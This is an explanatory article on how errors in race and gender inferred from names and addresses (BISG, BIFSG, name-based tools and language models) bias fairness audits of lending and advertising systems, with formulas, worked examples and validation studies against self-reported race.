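# How errors in inferred race and gender distort fairness measurement in lending, recommendation and advertising

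## Why auditors infer race and gender, and how the inference works

A fairness audit measures whether a decision system, such as a lender's approval model or the algorithm that chooses who sees an advertisement, gives different results to different groups. The auditor sorts people by race, gender or age and compares their results. Often the records don't include race or gender, so the auditor has to estimate it from other information in them, usually names and addresses. Researchers call this attribute inference.

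Errors in the estimates sometimes shrink the measured gap between groups and sometimes enlarge it. The effect depends largely on whether the errors are related to the outcome, for instance whether the Black borrowers whom a method mistakes for White are more likely to get the loan than other Black borrowers.

### What the audit tries to measure

The most common measure is demographic disparity, the difference between two groups in the rate of a favourable outcome. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, write it as

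δ = P(Y = 1 | A = a) − P(Y = 1 | A = b)

where Y = 1 means a favourable decision, A is the person's group, a is the advantaged group and b the disadvantaged one. If a lender approves 60% of White applicants and 45% of Black applicants, δ is 0.15.

Demographic disparity takes no account of whether the applicants were equally creditworthy. The gap in true positive rates does, by looking only at people who deserved the favourable decision. With T = 1 for an applicant who would repay, it is

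P(Y = 1 | T = 1, A = a) − P(Y = 1 | T = 1, A = b)

This asks more of the data, since a lender rarely learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid.

Search results, job candidates and recommended products come as ranked lists, where nobody is simply accepted or rejected. Here auditors measure exposure, the share of attention that the ranking gives to a group:

exposure of b = (sum of v(k) over the positions held by members of b) ÷ (sum of v(k) over all positions)

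The weight v(k) represents the attention that position k receives, and it decreases down the list. A common choice is v(k) = 1/log₂(k + 1), which gives the top four positions weights of 1, 0.63, 0.50 and 0.43. If two men hold the top two places in a list of four and two women hold the bottom two, the women make up half the list but get 36% of the exposure.

All three formulas need A, the group of each person.

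### Why the labels are missing

Auditors of American consumer lending infer race and gender mainly because the law restricts lenders from asking about them. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, bars a lender from asking about an applicant's race, color, religion, national origin or sex. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) lists narrow exceptions in *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*. Lenders must ask when a loan is secured on the applicant's home. They may also ask as part of a self-test of their own compliance, provided they tell applicants that answering is voluntary. Another exception covers some small-business credit, for which a pared-back collection rule has a compliance date of January 1, 2028, according to National Law Review's *CFPB Finalizes Slimmed-Down Section 1071 Small Business Lending Rule* (2026).

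Mortgage lenders hold self-reported race, while credit card and car loan companies mostly do not. Chen and colleagues point out that card and car lenders must show that they do not discriminate by race but may not ask applicants what race they are. Health plans had a milder version of this problem, since they could ask new members but not existing ones. Some countries are stricter than the United States. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (Dasanaike, 2026) notes that France prohibits the collection of racial and ethnic data entirely.

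Many online platforms could ask their members for their race but choose not to, because the question is sensitive and storing the answers creates a liability. A platform that wants to check its own algorithms then has to estimate race. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024) describes one way to do this, using members' surnames and the ZIP code areas where they live.

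Outside auditors have even less data, because a black-box audit gives them only the tools and reports available to any customer of the platform. An auditor who runs paired ads (two ads shown to the same audience at the same time) gets counts of viewers and perhaps a breakdown by age, gender and region. The auditor would not see viewers' race even if the platform had that data for every viewer.

### From a surname and an address to a probability

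The standard American method for inferring race is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which the RAND Corporation developed for research on health disparities. *Promises and Limits of Inferring Protected-Class Data for Disparate Impact Testing*, by Appel, Borden and colleagues, describes it as statistically combining a guess from the surname with a guess from the address. Both guesses use census data. The latest surname file, which the Census Bureau released in April 2026, gives the racial make-up of 156,620 surnames, each with at least 100 bearers. Other census tables give the racial make-up of small areas such as tracts, which typically have a few thousand residents.

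In the form that Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction*, use, the score for each racial group r, given surname s and area g, is

P(r | s) × P(r | g) ÷ P(r)

and dividing each group's score by the sum of all the scores turns them into probabilities.

The example below uses an invented applicant called Dana Halbrook. The national shares come from the 2020 census, with the smaller categories merged into "other". The figures for the surname and the tract are made up.

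| Group | National share | Share of people named Halbrook | Share of the tract | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 57.8% | 55% | 45% | 0.428 | 25.7% |
| Black | 12.1% | 38% | 38% | 1.193 | 71.7% |
| Hispanic | 18.7% | 3% | 10% | 0.016 | 1.0% |
| Asian | 5.9% | 1% | 3% | 0.005 | 0.3% |
| Other | 5.5% | 3% | 4% | 0.022 | 1.3% |

The auditor looks up the surname, then the census tract. The score for the Black row is 0.38 × 0.38 ÷ 0.121 = 1.193. Dividing that by 1.664, the sum of all five scores, gives an estimated 71.7% probability that the person is Black.

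Halbrook comes out as probably Black, even though most Halbrooks are White and White people are the largest group in the tract, because the method divides by each group's national share. The surname and tract shares both reflect that most Americans are White, and without the division the method would count that fact twice. The result therefore depends on how far each share departs from the national one. Black people make up 12.1% of the country but 38% of Halbrooks, about three times their national share, and their share of the tract is also about three times the national one. White people's share is a little below the national one in both. Two moderate departures in the same direction become strong evidence when they are multiplied together.

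If a surname is not in the census file, standard BISG uses the national racial shares instead, so the estimate depends only on the neighbourhood. Halbrook would then have a 45% probability of being White and a 38% probability of being Black. About 10% of Americans have an unlisted surname, and the share varies by race. In voter files from North Carolina and Florida, Dasanaike and Imai found no census match for the surnames of 16 to 18% of Asian voters, compared with 6 to 11% of White voters.

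BISG also assumes that surname and location are independent within a race. As Greengard and Gelman (2023) explain in *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation*, this means that once a person's race is known, their address gives no further information about their surname, or vice versa. The assumption fails for families, because relatives often share a surname and live near one another. Suppose a White family called Halbrook has lived in this tract for three generations. Most Halbrooks there are then White, whatever their neighbours' race, and the 71.7% is wrong for the whole family. The assumption can also fail within broad census categories, because Chinese, Korean and Vietnamese Americans all count as Asian but have different surnames and tend to live in different places.

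Bayesian Improved First Name and Surname Geocoding (BIFSG) adds the first name by multiplying each group's score by P(r | first name) ÷ P(r). This assumes that, within a race, first names are independent of surname and location. Gender inference usually needs only the first name. A typical tool, like one of those used in *The Legibility Gap* (2026), looks the name up in a large collection of records and returns "male" or "female" with a probability, which is near 0.5 for unisex names.

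### From a probability to a label

Many audits turn the probabilities into a hard label, a single group for each person. The simplest rule picks the group with the highest probability, which labels Halbrook as Black. Other auditors set a cutoff, such as the 75% that Appel and colleagues give as an example. Halbrook, at 71.7%, would then be labeled "unknown". Raising the cutoff makes the remaining labels more reliable but leaves more people without one. Chen and colleagues use the term "thresholded estimator" for a gap computed from these labels, excluding everyone below the cutoff.

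They proposed an alternative, the weighted estimator, which keeps everyone in. Halbrook counts as 0.717 of a Black applicant and 0.257 of a White one. If the lender approves the loan, 0.717 of an approval goes to the Black total and 0.257 to the White total. For any group u, the estimated approval rate is

Σ pᵢ(u) Yᵢ ÷ Σ pᵢ(u)

where pᵢ(u) is the probability that person i belongs to u, and Yᵢ is 1 if the lender approved person i and 0 if not.

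Weighting needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that among many people given a 72% probability of being Black, about 72% should describe themselves as Black. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, checked this on a sample of 19,998 voters from North Carolina, one of the few states whose voter file records self-reported race. When BISG's top probability was above 80%, the most probable group matched self-reported race about as often as the probability implied. At lower probabilities, BISG was overconfident. Among voters whose top probability was between 40% and 60%, that probability averaged 49%, but the most probable group was correct for only 36%. Some of that shortfall may come from the sample, which deliberately includes equal numbers of White, Black and Hispanic voters and so differs considerably from the population behind the census figures.

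### Missed members and false labels

Hard labels produce two kinds of error that people often confuse. Here is an invented group of 200 people, all labeled.

| True group | Labelled Black | Labelled White | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| White | 10 | 140 | 150 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

Of the 50 Black people, the method misses 20, or 40%. Of the 40 people labeled "Black", 10 are White, so the false discovery rate (FDR) of that label is 25%. The share missed is calculated along a row of the table, and the FDR down a column. Many papers instead report recall, which is one minus the share missed, and precision, which is one minus the FDR. In an audit that compares people by label, the FDR is the share of each labeled group that actually belongs to another group.

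A method can have a low false discovery rate (FDR) and still miss most members of a group. When Pipal and colleagues used the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 to classify their voters by name, 95.8% of those it labelled Black were Black, an FDR of about 4%. But it correctly labelled only 16.8% of the Black voters, because it left most of them unlabelled.

The FDR also depends on the racial make-up of the data. Suppose an auditor applies the method in the table, with the same error rates, to 20 Black people and 180 White people. It still misses 40% of the Black people and mislabels one White person in fifteen, so it labels 12 Black people and 12 White people as Black. The FDR doubles to 50%, even though overall accuracy rises from 85% to 90%. An auditor therefore cannot apply an FDR from a validation study to an audience with a different racial make-up, or assume that the FDR is low because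 accuracy is high.

Published figures need careful reading for the same reason. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, compared BIFSG labels with self-reported race for 1.85 million North Carolina voters and reported 73.9% accuracy for Black voters. In their table, this is the share of people labelled Black who reported being Black (280,480 of 379,681), so the FDR is 26%. BIFSG correctly identified 65% of the Black voters and labelled most of the rest White.

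### Who gets the wrong label

In the sample that Pipal and colleagues used, the share of each group that received the correct label varied widely:

| Method | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname only | 95.7% | 16.6% | 79.2% | 61.4% |
| BISG, surname and census tract | 88.0% | 62.5% | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| pyethnicity, a neural network reading the full name | 87.7% | 64.1% | 84.8% | 76.5% |

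Inferring race from surname alone misclassifies 82% of Black voters as White, because Black and White Americans share many surnames. Many enslaved people took, or had to take, the surnames of their White owners. Adding the voter's address corrects much of the error for Black voters but hardly any for Asian voters.

Language models might do better, but the evidence conflicts. Dasanaike gave Gemini 3 Flash each voter's full name and county and found that it identified 80.0% of Black voters in North Carolina, compared with 53.1% for BISG with county data. Pipal and colleagues got only 44.4% from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their prompt gave no county, described the voters as academic authors and allowed the answer "Unknown", so the two results are hard to compare. An auditor would have to validate the exact model and prompt they use.

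Errors in inferred gender fall mainly on women and on people with non-Western names. Pipal and colleagues cite a 2023 survey by Lockhart, King and Munsch of 19,924 scholars, in which the tools misgendered women 3.5 times as often as men. The best tool misgendered 43% of Chinese women, partly because men and women share many Chinese names when the names are written in the Latin alphabet. Every tool misclassified all 139 nonbinary respondents because the tools could only label people as male or female. Tools do much better on mostly Western names. In a small sample of cited political scientists, each tool that Pipal and colleagues tried agreed with a human coder on at least 97% of the people it labelled.

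According to Argyle and Barber (2024), as summarised by Dasanaike, BISG is most likely to mistake members of racial minorities for White when they live in wealthy, educated and politically active neighbourhoods. This happens because the formula uses the racial makeup of the tract as well as the surname. If Dana Halbrook moved to a tract that is 85% White, 6% Black, 4% Hispanic, 3% Asian and 2% other, the estimated probability of being White would be 79%, enough to pass a 75% cutoff. If Halbrook is Black, and the income that paid for the new address also helps to win the loan, the audit counts that approval as a White applicant's.

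## What the mathematics says about wrong labels and measured gaps

Counting Halbrook's loan as a White applicant's raises the White approval rate slightly and lowers the Black one. If the lender had turned Halbrook down, the same mistake would have had the opposite effect on both rates. Over thousands of applicants, such mistakes partly cancel, and the remaining distortion depends on the kind of error.

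Labelling error is independent if it is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same true group, and outcome-related otherwise. Epidemiologists call these nondifferential and differential misclassification.

### Independent error shrinks the gap

Take two groups, a and b, with true approval rates μ(a) and μ(b), and an auditor who compares people by hard label. Write F(a) for the FDR of label a, the share of people labelled a who really belong to b. Under independent error those people have b's approval rate, so

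measured rate for a = (1 − F(a)) × μ(a) + F(a) × μ(b)

measured rate for b = (1 − F(b)) × μ(b) + F(b) × μ(a)

Subtracting one line from the other gives

measured gap = (1 − F(a) − F(b)) × true gap

This shrinking is called attenuation. In the North Carolina voter file that Xin and colleagues used, the FDR was 26% for the label "Black" and 14% for the label "White", so the factor is 0.60. If a lender approves 60% of White applicants and 50% of Black ones, the audit finds 58.6% and 52.6%, and a 10-point gap becomes 6 points. (The calculation treats every wrongly labelled person as a member of the other group. Some of the voters were in fact Hispanic, Asian or something else. Among Black and White voters alone the FDRs are 23% and 11%, and the 10 points become 6.6.)

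The share of a group that the method misses does not appear in the formula. Under independent error, missing five out of six Black voters only reduces the auditor's sample size, because the voters the method does label are typical of the rest. The formula allows a reversed gap only if the two FDRs add up to more than 100%, which would mean that the labels are worse than chance.

The attenuation depends on the make-up of the data because the FDR does. In the earlier example of 50 Black and 150 White people, the FDRs were 25% and 12.5%, which shrinks a 10-point gap to 6.25 points. With the same error rates but 20 Black and 180 White people, the FDRs are 50% and 4.5%, and the same gap shrinks to about 4.5 points. Two lenders with the same true gap would therefore get different results from the same audit if the racial make-up of their applicants differed in this way.

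Fairness researchers often assume independent error outright. *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* (2022) cites three papers from 2020 and 2021 that do. The assumption is fragile, but it is convenient because an auditor who knows the two FDRs could divide the measured gap by the factor to recover the true gap.

### How little it takes to break the formula

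In the example of 200 people, the method labels 30 of the 50 Black applicants correctly and the other 20 as White, and it labels 10 of the 150 White applicants as Black. Suppose the lender approves 25 of the Black applicants (50%) and 90 of the White applicants (60%), and that the errors on White applicants are independent. The cases in the table differ only in which Black applicants got the 25 loans.

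| Approved among the 20 Black applicants labelled White | Approved among the 30 labelled Black | Measured White rate | Measured Black rate | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 58.75% | 52.5% | 6.25 points |
| 12 | 13 | 60% | 47.5% | 12.5 points |
| 8 | 17 | 57.5% | 57.5% | 0 |

The true gap is 10 points in every row. When the error is independent, the auditor measures a gap of 6.25 points. Moving two loans from correctly labelled to mislabelled Black applicants doubles the measured gap to 12.5 points, and moving two the other way reduces it to zero. The FDRs and overall accuracy are the same in every row, so the auditor could not tell from a standard accuracy report which row applies.

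Turning probabilities into labels can create errors that are related to the outcome. IARC's *Information bias*, a chapter on measurement error from the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, warns that this happens when researchers divide a continuous, imperfectly measured exposure into categories and disease risk depends on the continuous measure. BISG labels fit this description because the cutoff separates people partly by the racial make-up of their neighbourhood, and lending outcomes also vary by neighbourhood.

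### Two lenders and two neighbourhoods

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a town of two neighbourhoods. The high-income one has 70 residents from the advantaged group a and 30 from the disadvantaged group b. The low-income one has 30 from a and 70 from b. The auditor knows only where people live and assigns each person to the neighbourhood's majority group, so both labels have an FDR of 30%.

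One lender approves everyone in the high-income neighbourhood and no one in the low-income one. The true approval rates are 70% for group a and 30% for group b, a gap of 40 points. The auditor labels everyone in the high-income neighbourhood a and everyone in the low-income one b, and so measures rates of 100% and 0%, a gap of 100 points. The attenuation formula would give a measured gap of 16 points. It fails because the 30 members of b whom the auditor labels a are exactly the members of b who got loans.

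The other lender favours group b within each neighbourhood:

| Approval rate | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| High-income neighbourhood | 70% | 80% |
| Low-income neighbourhood | 20% | 30% |

Group b still does worse overall, with 45% approved against 55%, because most of its members live in the low-income neighbourhood. The true gap is 10 points, but the auditor measures a gap of 46 points (73% against 27%).

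Chen and colleagues built the examples to illustrate two causes of outcome-related error. First, outcomes can differ between neighbourhoods, so that people of the same group do better where group a is common. Second, outcomes can differ between groups within a neighbourhood. BISG also uses surnames, so for that method "neighbourhood" means any set of people it cannot tell apart, such as all the Halbrooks in one tract.

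A lender with no overall gap can appear to have one in the same way. Suppose it approves 60% of group a and 72% of group b in the high-income neighbourhood, and 30% of group a and 42% of group b in the low-income one. Both groups have an overall approval rate of 51%, but the auditor measures a gap of 25 points.

### The bias of the thresholded estimator

For the thresholded estimator, Chen and colleagues proved a general formula with three coefficients for each group. Collecting the terms gives a shorter version:

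error in the measured rate of group u = F(u) × Δ₁(u) − M(u) × Δ₂(u)

F(u) is the FDR of the label again. M(u) is the share of group u that the method misses, either by giving people the wrong label or by leaving them without one. Both Δ terms are comparisons with the members of u whom the method labels correctly:

- Δ₁(u) is the approval rate of the outsiders who wrongly carry the label u, minus that of the correctly labelled members. It mostly reflects differences between groups within a neighbourhood.
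- Δ₂(u) is the approval rate of the missed members of u, minus that of the correctly labelled members. It mostly reflects differences between neighbourhoods.

The error in the gap is the error for group a minus the error for group b. Under independent error, missed members do just as well as labelled ones, so Δ₂ is zero and only the attenuation formula remains.

For the lender that favours group b, F and M are both 0.3. In the high-income neighbourhood, where everyone carries the label a, members of b do 10 points better than members of a, so Δ₁(a) is +10. The missed members of a live in the low-income neighbourhood and do 50 points worse, so Δ₂(a) is −50. The error for group a is 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 50 = 18 points, which is the difference between the measured 73% and the true 55%. The same arithmetic gives an error of −18 points for group b, so the auditor overstates the gap by 36 points. Chen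 and colleagues use the example to illustrate differences within neighbourhoods, but under their theorem the lender's preference for group b accounts for only 6 of those points, and the difference between the neighbourhoods accounts for the other 30.

The thresholded estimator is sure to overstate the gap if two conditions hold. First, members of b do at least as well as members of a in the areas where either group is common enough for its label to apply. Second, each group does at least as well where a is common as where b is common. At least one of these differences must also be greater than zero. If all these differences have the opposite sign, the estimator is sure to understate the gap.

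Real lending probably falls in between. If White applicants have higher approval rates than their Black neighbours, the measured gap is pulled down, while better outcomes in mostly White areas pull it up. The result depends on the weights F and M, which both change with the auditor's choice of cutoff. A high cutoff lowers F and raises M, so differences between neighbourhoods dominate and the estimator tends to overstate the gap. Chen and colleagues found this pattern in mortgage records. Lowering the cutoff may bring the two errors closer to cancelling, but an auditor without true labels cannot tell when they do.

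To separate the two causes, Chen and colleagues simulated 12,000 people in three neighbourhoods where group a made up 20%, 50% and 80% of residents. A 75% cutoff left everyone in the middle neighbourhood unlabelled. When approval depended only on neighbourhood income, the thresholded estimator overstated the gap, and the overstatement grew as income counted for more in the decision. When they varied the income difference between groups within each neighbourhood, the overstatement was largest where group b earned more than group a, and it shrank as the difference reversed.

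### The bias of the weighted estimator

The weighted estimator has no cutoff and leaves nobody out, which makes its bias simpler. Chen and colleagues proved that, in a large sample with correct probabilities, the error comes from a single source:

error in the estimated rate of group u = − E[Cov(1{A = u}, Y | Z)] ÷ P(A = u)

Z is the information the method uses, here the neighbourhood. The indicator 1{A = u} equals 1 for members of u and 0 for everyone else. The covariance is positive if members of u do better than other people with the same Z, and E averages the covariance over all values of Z.

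With two groups the error in the gap has a more readable form. Let p be the probability that a resident of a neighbourhood belongs to group a, and d the true gap between groups a and b within that neighbourhood. Then

error in the weighted gap = − average of p(1 − p)d ÷ (P(a) × P(b))

Weighting divides a neighbourhood's approvals between the groups as if both had the same approval rate there. In a neighbourhood that is 70% group a, it gives 70% of the approvals and 70% of the rejections to a, whoever actually received them. This is harmless if neighbours of different groups do have the same approval rate. If members of a are approved more often than their neighbours in b, the estimator counts some of a's approvals as b's and understates the gap. If members of b are approved more often than their neighbours in a, it overstates the gap. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the probability p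 is 50% and falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 100%, so names and places that identify a person's race with near certainty add almost nothing to the error.

For the lender that looks only at neighbourhood, the weighted estimator gives exactly 40 points. For the lender that favours group b, it gives 18.4 points, which is much closer to the true 10 than 46 is.

The condition holds by construction when a model's decision depends only on certain inputs and the auditor estimates group probabilities from all of those inputs. People with the same Z then get the same decision whatever their group, so the weighted estimator has no bias if the probabilities are right. BISG doesn't meet this condition in a credit audit, since two people named Halbrook in the same census tract can have very different incomes and credit histories. Pipal and colleagues also found that BISG produces overconfident probabilities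 in some data, and Chen and colleagues' theorem does not account for that error.

### Regressing on the probability

An auditor can also regress the outcome on the probabilities. The auditor fits a line through the approval rates at different values of p, and its slope is the estimated gap between a person who certainly belongs to group a and one who certainly does not. *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (Kurbucz, 2026) gives two conditions for this to work. The probabilities must be calibrated, including among people with the same control variables. Among people with the same true group and controls, the average outcome must also not vary with the probability, which Kurbucz calls an exclusion restriction.

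If both conditions hold, the slope is not attenuated, even though the auditor never learns anyone's group. A calibrated probability has Berkson error, meaning that the true value scatters around the recorded one. IARC describes a study of children living near a lead smelter, in which researchers assigned every child the average blood lead level for their distance from the smelter. Individual children were above or below that average, which made the estimated effect of lead on intelligence less precise without biasing it.

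The regression relies on the exclusion restriction, which requires that neighbourhood makes no difference within a group. The weighted estimator needs nearly the opposite, that group makes no difference within a neighbourhood. The table shows the results of every method for the same town, without control variables, and adds a lender that approves 60% of group a and 50% of group b wherever they live. All figures are in percentage points.

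| Lender | True gap | Thresholded | Weighted | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks only at neighbourhood | 40 | 100 | 40 | 250 |
| Favours group b in both neighbourhoods | 10 | 46 | 18.4 | 115 |
| Same gap in both neighbourhoods | 10 | 4 | 1.6 | 10 |

In the bottom row, the labelling error is independent, and the thresholded estimate is 40% of the true gap, which matches the attenuation formula. The weighted estimate is even smaller, so weighting does not always correct attenuation. Regression gives the exact gap in the bottom row but impossible values in the other two, since a gap between two rates cannot exceed 100 points. The regression estimate for the lender that considers only neighbourhood is 250 points because the method counts everything that comes with living in a richer area as an effect of group.

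*Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (2023) uses the contrast to bound the true gap, with the weighted estimate as one bound and the regression estimate as the other. These bounds hold in the top and bottom rows of the table but fail for the lender that favours group b, where both estimates are too high.

Control variables can make the exclusion restriction more believable, but much of the problem may remain. Kurbucz tried the regression on UCI Adult, a public dataset with the incomes of 30,162 people, using a classifier that guessed race from occupation, family relationship, region of origin and similar details. The controls were age, education and sex. The four racial groups gave three contrasts. The regression came close to the figure from recorded race for one of them (0.034 against 0.028), but was about seven times too large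 for the other two. Occupation plainly affects income whatever a person's race, and Kurbucz's checks suggested that the exclusion restriction was what failed.

Replacing the probabilities with hard labels brings the attenuation back and can make the result look more certain than it is. Kurbucz ran simulations with 8,000 people and four groups, using each person's most probable group as the label. For the contrast that the data estimated least precisely, these labels gave a confidence interval 39% narrower than the one from the probabilities. The interval was meant to contain the true value 95% of the time but did so 1% of the time. Both requirements held in the simulations, so the labelling caused the whole failure.

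### Regressions with several groups

Lenders and insurers often measure gaps with a regression that has one coefficient for each racial label. Xin and colleagues worked out what those coefficients estimate when some labels are wrong. Write β(k) for the true effect of belonging to group k, which in a regression without controls is that group's average outcome. The expected coefficient for label j is

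Σ over k of (share of people labelled j who belong to k) × β(k)

Each coefficient is a mixture of the true effects for all the groups whose members are given that label. In the North Carolina voter file, only 20% of the people labelled "other" belonged to that category, while 35% were White and 27% were Black. A coefficient for "other" in that data would mostly reflect people outside the category. The group labelled "Black" is much less mixed, and most of the people wrongly included in it are White, so its coefficient moves towards the one for White people.

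With two groups the mixture formula reduces to attenuation. With three or more, a particular gap can grow even though the error is independent. An invented example:

| | Labelled White | Labelled Hispanic | Labelled Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| True approval rate of the group | 60% | 55% | 45% |
| Who carries the label | 90% White, 10% Black | 70% Hispanic, 30% Black | 75% Black, 25% White |
| Measured approval rate | 58.5% | 52% | 48.75% |

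The measured gap between White and Black applicants shrinks from 15 points to 9.75. The gap between White and Hispanic applicants grows from 5 points to 6.5, because the Black applicants labelled Hispanic lower the measured Hispanic rate. IARC describes the same effect in studies with several levels of exposure, where independent error can overstate the risk at a middle level and understate it at the highest.

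The overall spread is a different matter. Xin and colleagues measure it as the variance of the group averages, with each group weighted by its size, and prove that it cannot increase under two conditions:

- Neutrality: on average, each label goes to as many people as there are in the true group.
- Detailed balance: for every pair of groups, as many people move from one to the other by mistake as move back.

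Detailed balance implies neutrality but is stricter. Xin and colleagues describe the flows between Black and White voters in North Carolina as comparatively balanced, but this overstates the balance, since BIFSG labelled 140,072 Black voters as White and 82,036 White voters as Black.

The result holds without either condition, so the imbalance matters less than it seems to. Each label's coefficient is an average of the true effects of the people who carry that label, and replacing numbers with their group averages never raises their variance. So if the error is independent and each label is weighted by the number of people who carry it, the spread between labels is never larger than the spread between true groups.

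Xin and colleagues assume that the part of the outcome that true race doesn't explain averages zero in every true racial group. The mixture formula also requires it to average zero among people given each wrong label, which is easy to overlook in the derivation. In their insurance data, this second requirement did not hold, and the measured gap for Black drivers was larger than the true one.

### True positive rates

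The weighted estimator can also measure gaps in true positive rates, by counting only the applicants who would repay. Chen and colleagues' theorem does not cover that use, because the group probabilities now also determine the denominator, the estimated number of deserving people in each group. Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024), in *De-Biasing the Bias*, derived a formula for this and several related measures, including false positive rates. Applied to the true positive rate, it is

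error = [(1 − Rw) × R × e₁ − Rw × (1 − R) × e₀] ÷ q

R is the true positive rate for all applicants, Rw is the weighted estimate of that rate for the group, and q is the true share of creditworthy applicants who belong to the group. The terms e₁ and e₀ are the average errors in the group probabilities for creditworthy applicants who got the loan and for those the lender turned down, respectively. Each error is the inferred probability minus the truth (1 for members, 0 for others).

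Suppose 1,000 applicants would repay, 200 of them Black and 800 White. The lender approves 120 of the Black applicants (60%) and 600 of the White ones (75%), a gap of 15 points. The inferred probabilities of being Black add up to 200, the correct total. But they add up to 130 among approved applicants, 120 of whom are Black, and to 70 among rejected applicants, 80 of whom are Black. The weighted estimate of the approval rate is then 130 ÷ 200 = 65% for Black applicants and 590 ÷ 800 = 73.75% for White applicants, so the estimated gap is 8.75 points instead of 15. The average errors are small, at +1.4 percentage points among approved applicants (e₁) and −3.6 among rejected ones (e₀).

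The errors could just as easily go in the opposite direction. If the Black applicants who get loans tend to live in mostly White areas, their inferred probabilities of being Black will be too low. If the probabilities added up to 110 among the approved applicants and 90 among the rejected, the estimated gap would be 21.25 points. In both cases, an auditor who checked only the total number of Black applicants would find nothing wrong.

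Wastvedt and colleagues applied their method to an algorithm that predicts osteoporosis. They argue that errors in inferred race are probably unrelated to the disease, since they see no reason for osteoporosis to be more common among people whose surnames are unusual for their race or who live among neighbours of another race. The argument is much weaker for loans, because where people live is related to their income and wealth.

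In their simulations, the bias grew as the outcome depended more strongly on true group in ways the inferred probabilities did not capture. Increasing the sample from 1,000 people to 10,000 reduced random sampling error but left the bias unchanged. Sampling error was usually larger than the bias, but the default setting gave the auditor almost perfect group probabilities. A large lender's audit has little sampling error, so bias would account for most of its total error.

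### Equal results by label can hide unequal results by group

Under independent error, a measured gap of zero means a true gap of zero, because the attenuation formula only multiplies the true gap by a factor. This does not necessarily hold when error is related to the outcome, as Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026) prove with a counterexample in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*. They call the result folklore and say they could find no precise reference for it.

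Their example concerns scores that a company adjusts until people with either inferred label have exactly the same distribution. If a lender approves everyone with an adjusted score above 0.55, the example gives these results for 100 people:

| True group | Labelled plus | Labelled minus | Approved overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plus (50 people) | 20 of 40 approved | 10 of 10 approved | 60% |
| Minus (50 people) | none | 20 of 50 approved | 40% |
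| Approved, by label | 50% | 50% | |

The labels are right for 90 of the 100 people, and everyone labelled "plus" belongs to that group. The audit finds a gap of zero, but the true gap is 20 points because the ten mislabelled people all have high scores.

Generali Lince and colleagues give a related example in which a company uses inferred groups to correct a model. The correction produces equal results when the company knows everyone's true group. When it uses each person's most probable group instead, half of one true group scores above 0.625, compared with a quarter of the other.

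## Tests against self-reported race in lending, insurance and other services

Researchers can measure how inferred race distorts a gap between racial groups only when they have another record of people's race. They calculate the gap once with the recorded race and once with the inferred race. The people and outcomes are the same both times, so any difference comes from the labels. Few datasets allow this comparison, but American mortgage records include race by law, a few states ask voters for it, and some business owners and ride-hailing customers have volunteered it.

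Early mortgage studies found that inferred race overstates racial gaps, while a study of small-business loans found that it understates them by about 40%. Much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers used the race probabilities.

### Mortgages

The earliest of these tests came out of a dispute about car loans. Federal regulators had used BISG to accuse car lenders, starting with Ally Bank, of charging minority borrowers more. The American Financial Services Association (AFSA), which represents consumer lenders, commissioned a study from two consultants, Baines and Courchane (2014), whose *Fair Lending* tested BISG on mortgage data, where race is recorded. One of their tests labelled people as Black at an 80% cutoff, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *AFSA Study Disputes Bureau's Indirect Auto Finance Methodology*. Baines and Courchane found that regressions using inferred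 race tended to overstate racial gaps. AFSA's list of key findings, also titled *Fair Lending*, is slightly more guarded, describing overstatement as a likely result of the errors.

AFSA's members had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but Zhang (2018) reached the same one, also using mortgage data. Xin and colleagues describe both studies.

Neither result had an accepted explanation. Chen and colleagues looked for one in about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012. The public records don't include applicants' names, so the researchers inferred race from the census tract alone, using the tract's racial make-up as each applicant's probabilities. One tract in Autauga County, Alabama, was 86% White, 10% Black, 2% Hispanic and 1% Asian or Pacific Islander. Every applicant from that tract gets the label "White" at a cutoff of 0.5 or 0.8, and no applicant gets a label at 0.9.

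The thresholded estimator overstated the gaps in approval rates between White applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, and the overstatement tended to grow as the cutoff rose. Nearly all of it came from underestimating the Black and Hispanic approval rates, since the estimate for White applicants was about right.

The reason is clearest at the highest cutoff, 0.9, where only applicants living in tracts more than 90% Black are labelled Black. Lenders approved Black applicants in these tracts less often than Black applicants elsewhere, so the estimate describes a part of the group that does worse than the rest. White applicants show no such pattern, and those who lived outside the mostly White tracts did slightly better, if anything, than those inside.

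A high cutoff also discards most of the data. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the share of unclassified applicants from 6.5% to 63%. When location is the only clue, an auditor who uses 0.9 compares people in nearly all-Black tracts with people in nearly all-White ones and leaves out everyone in more mixed tracts.

On the same applications, the weighted estimator understated the approval gaps for Black and Hispanic applicants because most people lived in tracts where lenders approved White applicants more often than Black or Hispanic ones.

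The true gap therefore lay between the two estimates, but the two estimates do not always bound it. For Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, the thresholded estimator could overstate or understate the gap with White applicants, and the weighted estimator understated it very slightly. When both estimates are too low, the true gap is above both. Chen and colleagues point out that Asian and Pacific Islander Americans tend to live in more mixed areas, and that they differ less from White Americans in income and similar measures than Black and Hispanic Americans do.

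BISG also uses surnames, so its errors should follow neighbourhoods less closely than the errors in this test. Chen and colleagues still attribute most of the overstatement in the earlier BISG studies to the same cause. Their explanation seems reasonable for an 80% cutoff, because many Black applicants with common surnames can pass it only if they live in a mostly Black tract.

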